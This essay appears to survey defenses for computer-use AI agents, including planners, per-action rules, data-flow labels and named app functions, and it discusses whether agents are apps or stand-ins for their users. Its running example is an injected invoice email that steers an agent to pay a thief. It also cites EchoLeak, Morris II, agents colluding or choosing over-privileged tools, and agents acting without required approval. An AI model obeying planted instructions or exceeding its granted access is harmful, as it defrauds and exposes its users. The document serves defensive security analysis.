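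The attacker in these tests knew the user's task and could roughly predict the plan. Foerster and colleagues expect specific actions such as bank transfers to be harder to steer than routine ones, because the attacker may have to cause several consistent false readings. The copied invoice could need only one false reading: if the perception model picks the wrong email, the agent follows the plan correctly and pays the thief. The plan also doesn't prevent another app from coming to the front just before a click.

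### Rules for each action

CSAgent, described in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), checks each of an agent's actions just before it happens. App developers and system administrators prepare the rules before anyone uses the agent. A language model can draft the rules from an app's documentation or source code, and people can then correct them.

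The rules depend on the user's task. For example, an agent may delete a specific file only if the user mentioned it, but when cleaning up temporary files, it may delete any sufficiently old file in a designated folder. Some actions, such as resetting the system, always require the user's confirmation.

When the user makes a request, a language model selects the matching purposes from the developer's list and extracts details such as a recipient's name. The model uses only the user's words and trusted system data, so a planted email can't change which purposes it selects. Before each action, CSAgent checks the rules for those purposes. If a check fails, CSAgent can ask the user or tell the agent why it blocked the action.

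When an agent works through an Android screen, CSAgent must first determine what a tap would do. It reads the structured description of the screen, identifies the button at the chosen coordinates and looks up the function that the button runs. Preparing this lookup required the app's source code, which many developers don't publish. Developers could prepare it themselves, but they would have to update it as their apps changed.

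Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked 99.36 percent of attacks across three benchmarks. This figure is based on a geometric mean, and the ordinary average would be about 98.9 percent. On AgentDojo, CSAgent reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 47.18 to 1.97 percent. The tests for command-line and Android agents were less realistic. The researchers paired users' requests with actions that violated them and checked whether CSAgent blocked those actions.

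CSAgent increased the time tasks took by an average of 6.83 percent, but by 48.46 percent on AgentDojo. It also reduced task completion by 9.33 percent on average. During attacks on AgentDojo, agents completed 35.48 percent of the users' tasks, down from 53.75 percent without CSAgent. Many of those tasks relied on email or web pages, which the researchers classified as untrusted. When a rule fails in normal use, CSAgent can ask the user and continue, but the tests ended the task immediately.

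The invoice would probably cause such an interruption. A bank might require the user's request to name the payee, and "Pay the invoice in my mail" doesn't. CSAgent would then prompt the user, who might notice the thief's account number if the prompt included it.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSentinel* that writing specific rules for every tool is not feasible, because an agent can use almost any program on a computer. Their system monitors lower-level operations, such as starting programs, changing files and connecting to the network, and pauses sensitive ones while it checks them using fixed rules and a language model. In 60 attack scenarios, it stopped an average of 79.6 percent of attacks. It needs no list of each app's buttons, but a payment to a thief may look the same as a legitimate one at that level, because the banking app connects to the same server for both.

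### Tracking where data came from

Information flow control tracks who supplied the account number, which neither a fixed plan nor a rule about transfers reveals. It attaches labels to data, and the labels stay with the data as programs copy or combine it. One kind of label records who may see the data, and another records how far to trust it. The system checks these labels before a sensitive action.

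In the invoice example, the tax return would be labeled as private, and a rule could prevent the agent from emailing it. The account number would be labeled as coming from an email, and another rule could prevent emailed text from determining who receives a payment.

*AOHP* (2026) describes an Android-based system that limits what an agent can do with private data across several steps of a task. The agent works with references to sensitive values, and the operating system checks the data's labels before the data is displayed, stored, submitted or sent. This addresses a gap in Android's existing checks, which don't connect the text an agent reads in one app with the text it types in another.

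Language models make labels hard to maintain. If a model reads an email, a contract and a web page and then writes a sentence, the system can't reliably tell which sources influenced the sentence, so the safe choice is to give it the labels of all three. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that after enough steps every piece of data has every label, and the labels no longer help. Dropping labels is also risky, because a model can paraphrase private text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted could block much of an agent's useful work.

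Screenshots are also difficult to label because one image may contain an email, a notification from another app and the mail program's own buttons. If the system labels the whole image as untrusted, the agent can't rely on the buttons either. Labeling each part separately requires a trustworthy record of which app drew it.

CaMeL avoids some of the mixing because ordinary software, not a model, carries stored values from one step to the next. The interpreter could therefore label the account number when reading it from the email and keep that label when filling in the payment form. The original CaMeL and Fides included rules for such labels. Foerster and colleagues left those rules out of their desktop version of CaMeL, partly because a rule about data is hard to apply to a click whose meaning depends on what is on the screen.

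Another way to trace influence is to remove an input and see whether the agent's action changes. If the agent would pay a different account without the attacker's email, that email influenced the payment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that repeating the agent's work in this way causes substantial delays.

Tracing is easier after the agent has finished. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs how information moved through an agent's model, tools and memory. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 out of 1 on a benchmark of 400 scenarios that its developers built, compared with 0.522 for Fides. The score penalizes both missed flows and false alarms. NeuroTaint could help explain how a tax return leaked, but it couldn't stop the email because it runs only after the agent has finished.

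Even perfect labels wouldn't be enough to decide whether to pay the bill. The genuine invoice also arrived by email, so a strict rule against using text from email in payments would block that payment too. Information flow control allows exceptions called endorsements, which let a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a specific purpose. For example, the bank might endorse an account number that the user has paid before. A digital signature on the email would be a weaker reason for endorsement, because it would show who sent the invoice but not whether the user owed the money.

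### Named functions

A click specifies only a point on the screen. A function call has a name and arguments of fixed types, so a system can allow one function and refuse another without interpreting a picture of the screen.

Android's AppFunctions work this way. An example in Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* is `createTask`, which takes a title as text and, optionally, a date and a location. Android keeps an index of the functions that apps declare. An assistant searches the index, chooses a function and fills in the arguments. Android then runs the function if the assistant has permission.

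In another example from Google, a user asks for the ingredients in a recipe that Lisa emailed, and the assistant calls `searchEmails` in the mail app and `addItemsToShoppingList` in a second app. Text from the email still reaches the second app, so a line planted in the email could add an unwanted item to the list. But an assistant limited to these two functions could not forward the email or spend money.

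Apple's App Intents and Microsoft's agent connectors are similar. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI programs to tools, and Windows lists them in a registry where agents can find them. For example, agents can read and change files through the File Explorer connector that Microsoft supplies.

| Interface | Who can call other apps' functions | Who controls access | Availability |
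|---|---|---|---|
| Android AppFunctions | Assistants that the system authorizes | Users can allow or deny an agent access to each app | Android 16 and later, with Gemini access through a developer preview |
| Apple App Intents | Siri and other Apple features, such as Shortcuts | Developers can require authentication or confirmation for each action | Released |
| Windows agent connectors | Agents on the computer | Users and administrators control each agent's access to each connector | Preview |

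Named functions make precise permissions possible, but these systems don't always offer users such permissions. The Android access records that utzcoz found cover a whole app, so a user who lets an assistant search a mail app may also be letting it send mail, if the app offers both functions. App developers can switch off individual functions, but that doesn't let a user allow one function for a single task.

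Apple lets developers control individual actions, but they have to set the controls themselves. According to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*, an action runs without authentication by default, even on a locked device. Developers can also have an app ask for confirmation before an action. Apple's *App Intents updates* lists newer options, including prompts before destructive changes to shared items and a way to undo actions. In a forum post titled *Enhancement*, a developer asked Apple to add a system-wide check that would examine each action and its arguments, then allow it, block it or ask the user. Such a check could enforce limits even where an app's developer had set none.

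On Windows, calls to connectors go through a part of the operating system that handles permissions, consent and logging, according to TechSpective (2025). Programs installed without a verified package identity can't run their connectors in the contained environment Windows normally uses. Microsoft keeps these connectors out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Turning it on to get one older program working may also weaken the protection against others.

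For the invoice, a banking app could offer a function called `payBill` that takes an account number and an amount. Checking the types wouldn't prevent a payment to the thief, whose account number is as valid as the electrician's. A safer version would accept only a reference to a payee the user had already saved. App Intents similarly lets an argument refer to an item in the app's own data, such as a song. Adding a payee would then be a separate function with its own confirmation. An agent with permission only for `payBill` could still pay the electrician the wrong amount, but it couldn't send money to the thief.

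### Falling back to the screen

These limits only help if the agent can't do the same thing by tapping through the app. Suppose a user lets an assistant call `payBill` but not the function for adding a payee. If the assistant can also operate the banking app through Android's Computer Control, it could add a thief as a payee that way. utzcoz found no links between the code for AppFunctions and the code for Computer Control, so a restriction on one may not apply to the other.

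Blocking agents from using the screen would make them much less useful, because many apps don't offer suitable functions. Developers have to write and maintain these functions, and an old program may have no one updating it. To make an app's functions available to Gemini, a developer also has to register the app with Google and submit it through the preview program. Computer Control needs no work from the app's developer, so it is attractive for apps that have no functions.

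Letting the agent choose between an app's screen and its functions is risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that agents often choose a tool with more privileges when a more limited one would do. The operating system could instead block the agent from using an app's screen whenever the app offered a function for the task, unless the user agreed. Someone would still have to decide which functions the task required.

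### Deriving limits from a request

All these remedies depend on knowing what the user has authorized, but the user has supplied only one sentence. "Pay the invoice in my mail" doesn't specify which invoice to pay if there are two, how much the agent may spend, or whether it may add a new payee, pay a late fee or follow a link to a payment page. A planner has to guess the answers when it writes its steps. CSAgent's developers have to anticipate them in their rules, and a system that tracks data must be told which exceptions the user would accept.

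*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a correct translation as one in which the formal policy allows the same actions as the user's words in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous. If the policy is wrong, software can enforce it exactly and still allow a payment the user never wanted.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) presents a more hopeful case. Employers give people broad permissions because setting new ones for every task would be too much work, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions immediately. However capable an agent is, it can't misuse a credential it never receives. Permissions limited to the task therefore help protect apps the task clearly doesn't need, such as the photo library. They help less with the banking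 app, because the access the agent needs to pay the electrician also lets it pay the thief.

*RATION* (2026) combines explicit limits in a request with rules for similar tasks. If the user names a recipient, the system restricts the agent to that recipient. When the user leaves a limit out, the system uses one based on a category of past requests. For the invoice, the category might allow the agent to read mail and make one payment. But past requests are a poor guide to an unusual bill, and a limit high enough for most invoices would also allow the thief's $180.

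*Sapien* (2026) has a language model write a new policy from each request, without using the untrusted content the agent will read later. Its evaluation assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and checks whether the policy would allow any attack. The paper argues that current models can provide strong protection this way without people writing or checking the policies.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They had a language model write policies for the same functions several times, with settings meant to minimize random variation. The policies had an average similarity of 0.76 out of 1, and only 0.60 when the researchers compared their meaning. Newer models may be more consistent, but they could still make the same wrong guess every time.

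The limits may also have to change during the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a follow-up request can change the access an agent needs. If the user later says, "Pay the others too," the system has to work out which bills "the others" are. The answer may depend on emails the agent has already read, including the attacker's, so untrusted text could influence the new limits even though the request came from the user.

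A system can ask the user about decisions it can't settle. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Janus, a system that applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining decisions to an assistant that can consult the user. Models seem to follow such rules well when the rules are clear. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 trials. They correctly went ahead in 73.5 percent of the trials where the rules allowed it, though most of the errors came from four flawed sets of test questions. The experiment gave models written rules, so it didn't test whether they could work out what a user had left unsaid.

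For the invoice, one question might be enough. The bank could ask the user to approve the account number if it differs from the one they last used to pay the electrician. If this is the electrician's first bill, the bank has no earlier payment for comparison, so the user would have to call the electrician to check the number.

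## Is the agent an app or a stand-in for the user?

People disagree about who should decide what an agent may do. Suppose Alice sends a user her new address in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the user asks an agent to copy it into the calendar. If the agent is another company's app, Signal has good reason to keep it out. If it stands in for the user, it is only doing what the user could do by hand. Microsoft compares agents to employees, which would mean allowing the task but limiting and recording what the agent does.

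### The agent as another company's app

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, is the most prominent advocate of keeping agents out of other apps. Signal, like ordinary apps, has limited access to the device it runs on. Computer Weekly reports Whittaker's point that it has no administrator-level access to a phone or computer and can't read the user's calendar. On this view, another company's agent has no more right to read messages in Signal than Signal has to read the calendar.

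Signal encrypts messages in transit but has to decrypt them so that people can read them. It then relies on the operating system to keep other software from reading them too. Tiwari and Whittaker called this separation a "blood-brain barrier" in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025. An agent that reads the screen crosses that barrier, and Fortune (2025) quotes Whittaker as saying that such access "nullifies our reason for being".

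The agent may send Alice's message to its developer's servers, where Signal can't protect it. According to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, the core of the argument is that an agent makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy. That goes too far, because encryption still protects the messages from Signal itself and from anyone who intercepts them.

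Signal first acted against Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns the contents into a searchable database. In 2025, Signal blocked screenshots of its own window with a setting that streaming services use to stop people from recording films. Whittaker (2026) announced similar protection for phones in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*. By default, Signal now prevents screenshots on iOS 27, and on Android it blocks them when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An agent might still find Signal's data in the device's files, and Signal couldn't offer the protection on macOS without badly damaging the app.

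Signal wants operating systems to give developers a simple way to keep agents out of their apps. In the conference talk, Whittaker went further and proposed letting agents inspect an app only if its developer has opted in through a signed declaration that comes with the app.

Apple instead lets users decide, and since October they have been able to exclude individual apps from Siri in iOS 27.2 (*The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had campaigned for this setting (Klosowski, *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, 2026). It also welcomed Signal's block (Klosowski, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, 2026).

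Apple's setting doesn't help Alice if the user never changes it. Siri may be able to read her messages on the user's phone, however she sets up her own. Signal's default applies to both phones until one of their owners turns it off. This is a strong reason to give developers some control, since only Signal can choose a default for everyone in a conversation.

Alice has always had to trust the user, who could photograph the screen or forward her message, but Whittaker argues that letting an agent do one job can mean agreeing to far more. In the talk, transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker compares it to letting five people in to fix the plumbing, on the condition that they keep copies of the keys and can let in anyone they like. The comparison fits an agent with lasting access to every app much better than one that Android limits to a few apps for a single session.

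### The agent as a user

The December 2025 essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* takes the opposite view, describing agents as "computer users, not software applications". There is a strong case for this, because app sandboxes are designed to protect apps from each other, not to stop a device's owner from moving information between them. If the user may copy Alice's address by hand, it seems odd for Signal to forbid them from asking software to do it.

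The rules for apps also offer less protection on desktop computers, which have few barriers between programs. Alpert (2025) points out that a useful agent needs permission to get past most of those barriers.

The essay criticizes current agents for having all of their user's authority, which people rarely share even with someone they trust. It proposes giving each agent its own account, with a list of the files, commands and network addresses it may use, limits on memory and processor time, and no administrator rights. The agent would then be a second user of the device rather than a stand-in for the first. Calling an agent a user therefore supports separate accounts more than it supports giving the agent free use of the owner's screen.

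The essay also proposes that apps offer agents a dedicated set of functions, through a part of the operating system that checks permissions and keeps records. A user who wanted an agent to draft emails but never send them could withhold the sending function. Developers would choose which functions to offer. If Signal offered none, an agent limited to these functions couldn't read Alice's message. This would be close to the opt-in rule Whittaker proposed, even though the essay starts from the opposite view of what an agent is.

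### The agent as an insider

In computer security, an insider is someone with legitimate access to an organization's systems who might misuse it, whether maliciously, by mistake or because an attacker has taken over their account. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends giving agents only the access their role requires, as companies do with employees. It also recommends that each agent have its own identity and a person accountable for it.

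Microsoft's chief executive developed the idea in October 2026 in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies should therefore assume from the start that a model is compromised, keep the controls outside it, and make sure an authorized person can stop it mid-task. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

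This approach covers mistakes as well as attacks. A Microsoft blog post from the same month, reposted as *Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, warns that agents may behave in unintended ways or collude with other agents even when no one has compromised them. Whittaker notes that an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has only a 21 percent chance of completing 30 steps without an error (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, but an agent may be unable to take back a message it has already sent.

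In a blog post, Microsoft proposes "Guardian Agents" that check every action by other agents before it happens. Nadella had warned that using one model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes", so the guardians would also need fixed limits that no model controls.

Insider controls are also designed for organizations with staff to write policies and read logs. The user who wants Alice's address in the calendar would have to act as employer, security department and accountable owner.

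### How far an agent resembles its user

An agent that works on the user's screen can reach nearly everything the user can, so in that respect it is a stand-in for the user. But some reasons for trusting a user with this access don't apply to an agent.

Users generally act in their own interests and live with the results. An agent's developer, however, decides how to train the model and where the agent's screenshots go, and can change the agent's behavior with an update. Tiwari and Whittaker argue that building agents into operating systems turns a fairly neutral foundation into one that pursues goals under a company's control. A developer may serve its users well, and a human assistant has interests too, but an agent's user has to trust the company as well as the program.

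On-screen text can also change what an agent is trying to do. People fall for fraud too, but they don't usually mistake a stranger's instruction to forward a tax return for their own idea, as agents sometimes do. Agents also read messages that a person would ignore. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that Tiwari described in the talk, an attacker could steal data with an email the recipient never opened. The recipient only had to ask Copilot to summarize unread mail.

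Li and colleagues relate this weakness to mechanisms that agents lack. They checked coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 missing, most of them protections. They propose treating the agent as an operating system because it allocates the computer's resources, controls access to them and keeps information between sessions. But it doesn't separate trusted from untrusted material. Human users have no built-in mechanism for this either, but they are much better at remembering who asked for what.

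An agent that clicks through the screen may be slower than a person, but one connected directly to services can do far more than a person could follow. Whittaker estimates that planning a trip from Paris to Berlin could easily involve hundreds of requests to banks, airlines, calendars and other services. The December essay adds that one agent service can act for many users at once and so collect data on a large scale. Some information has been fairly safe mainly because copying it by hand is tedious.

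Accountability is harder too. A user who sends Alice's address to the wrong person can explain what happened and take the blame. When an agent sends it, the user may never have seen that step, yet Google holds users responsible for what Gemini does. Nadella likewise says that a model provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility. But a company can require records that don't depend on the model's output, which few people could arrange at home.

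People also differ, so a trick that fools one may fail on another, while copies of the same model on millions of phones are likely to share its weaknesses. Tiwari gave the example of Morris II, a demonstration in which planted text contained instructions for an email assistant to do something harmful and pass the text on, so that it could spread from account to account. However, a developer can correct every copy of a model with one update. Nadella advises companies not to depend on a single model for anything important, but a phone may have only one assistant with this much access.

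### The comparison with screen readers

Blind people have used screen readers for decades. These have much the same access to other apps as agents do, and many agents use the same interfaces. An operating system can therefore allow such access without giving it to every app.

The comparison with a screen reader fails because an agent chooses the next action itself. Suppose someone hacks Alice's account and uses it to send a message asking the user to forward the whole chat to an unfamiliar number. A screen reader would read the message aloud and wait for the user to decide what to do, but an agent might forward the chat. Google makes a similar distinction between fixed scripts and autonomous agents in its rules for the accessibility interface.

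For some people, an agent could itself be assistive technology. Someone who can't use their hands may be able to operate a phone with a switch, one selection at a time, but might much prefer to ask an agent to put Alice's address in the calendar. A ban on all agents would take that option away. Limiting the agent to the two apps and requiring the user's approval before it sends anything would preserve most of the benefit.

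Whittaker wants to keep accessibility settings for the people who need them and objects to agents using them as a "skeleton key". But measures against agents can also harm disabled users. When Signal blocked Recall, it acknowledged that screen readers and magnifiers might stop working properly, so it made the block easy to turn off. A user who turns it off to read messages loses its protection, and so do that user's contacts.

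Google's restrictions have a similar drawback. Password managers and automation apps lose access to the accessibility interface when Android's optional Advanced Protection Mode is on, according to Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility*. heise online's *Android 17* gives the example of Bitwarden, a password manager that uses the interface to find the fields in login forms. People who want the strictest security may therefore have to give up a tool that helps them use strong passwords.

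### Competition between assistants

A company that blocks an agent may be protecting its users, its business or both. Amazon is suing Perplexity, claiming that Perplexity's shopping agent creates privacy vulnerabilities. The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) notes that Amazon is also developing its own shopping agents. Amazon's privacy complaint could be right, but the company would also gain if customers couldn't use a competitor's agent. The December essay suggests that Chinese app companies had a similar motive for resisting ByteDance's phone agent, because their users' information and posts are among their main assets.

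Signal's motives are easier to trust, since a nonprofit runs it and it blocks both Apple's and Google's assistants. But if operating systems let every developer refuse agents, Amazon could refuse them too, and a shopper might need a store's permission to use an independent agent to compare its prices. According to the essay, users will leave apps that shut agents out. That seems less likely with a messaging app, because a user can't easily take their friends to another one.

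The companies that make operating systems have even more control. On phones, Google and Apple reserve the broadest powers for built-in assistants. Whittaker compares the major operating systems to oceans in which every app has to swim. But Signal's proposals would still depend on the companies that own those systems to provide the controls and explain how their agents work.

Neither the app view nor the user view justifies giving an assistant special access just because its developer also makes the phone's software. If agents are apps, Siri and Gemini should follow the same rules as their competitors. If an agent stands in for the user, the user should be able to choose which agent to use.

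Users already have to trust the maker of their operating system, which is the best argument for reserved access. But an honest company's agent can still follow a stranger's instructions, and Microsoft's own blog post says that advanced models can't be trusted, whatever their origin. The operating system would therefore need to restrict the built-in assistant too.
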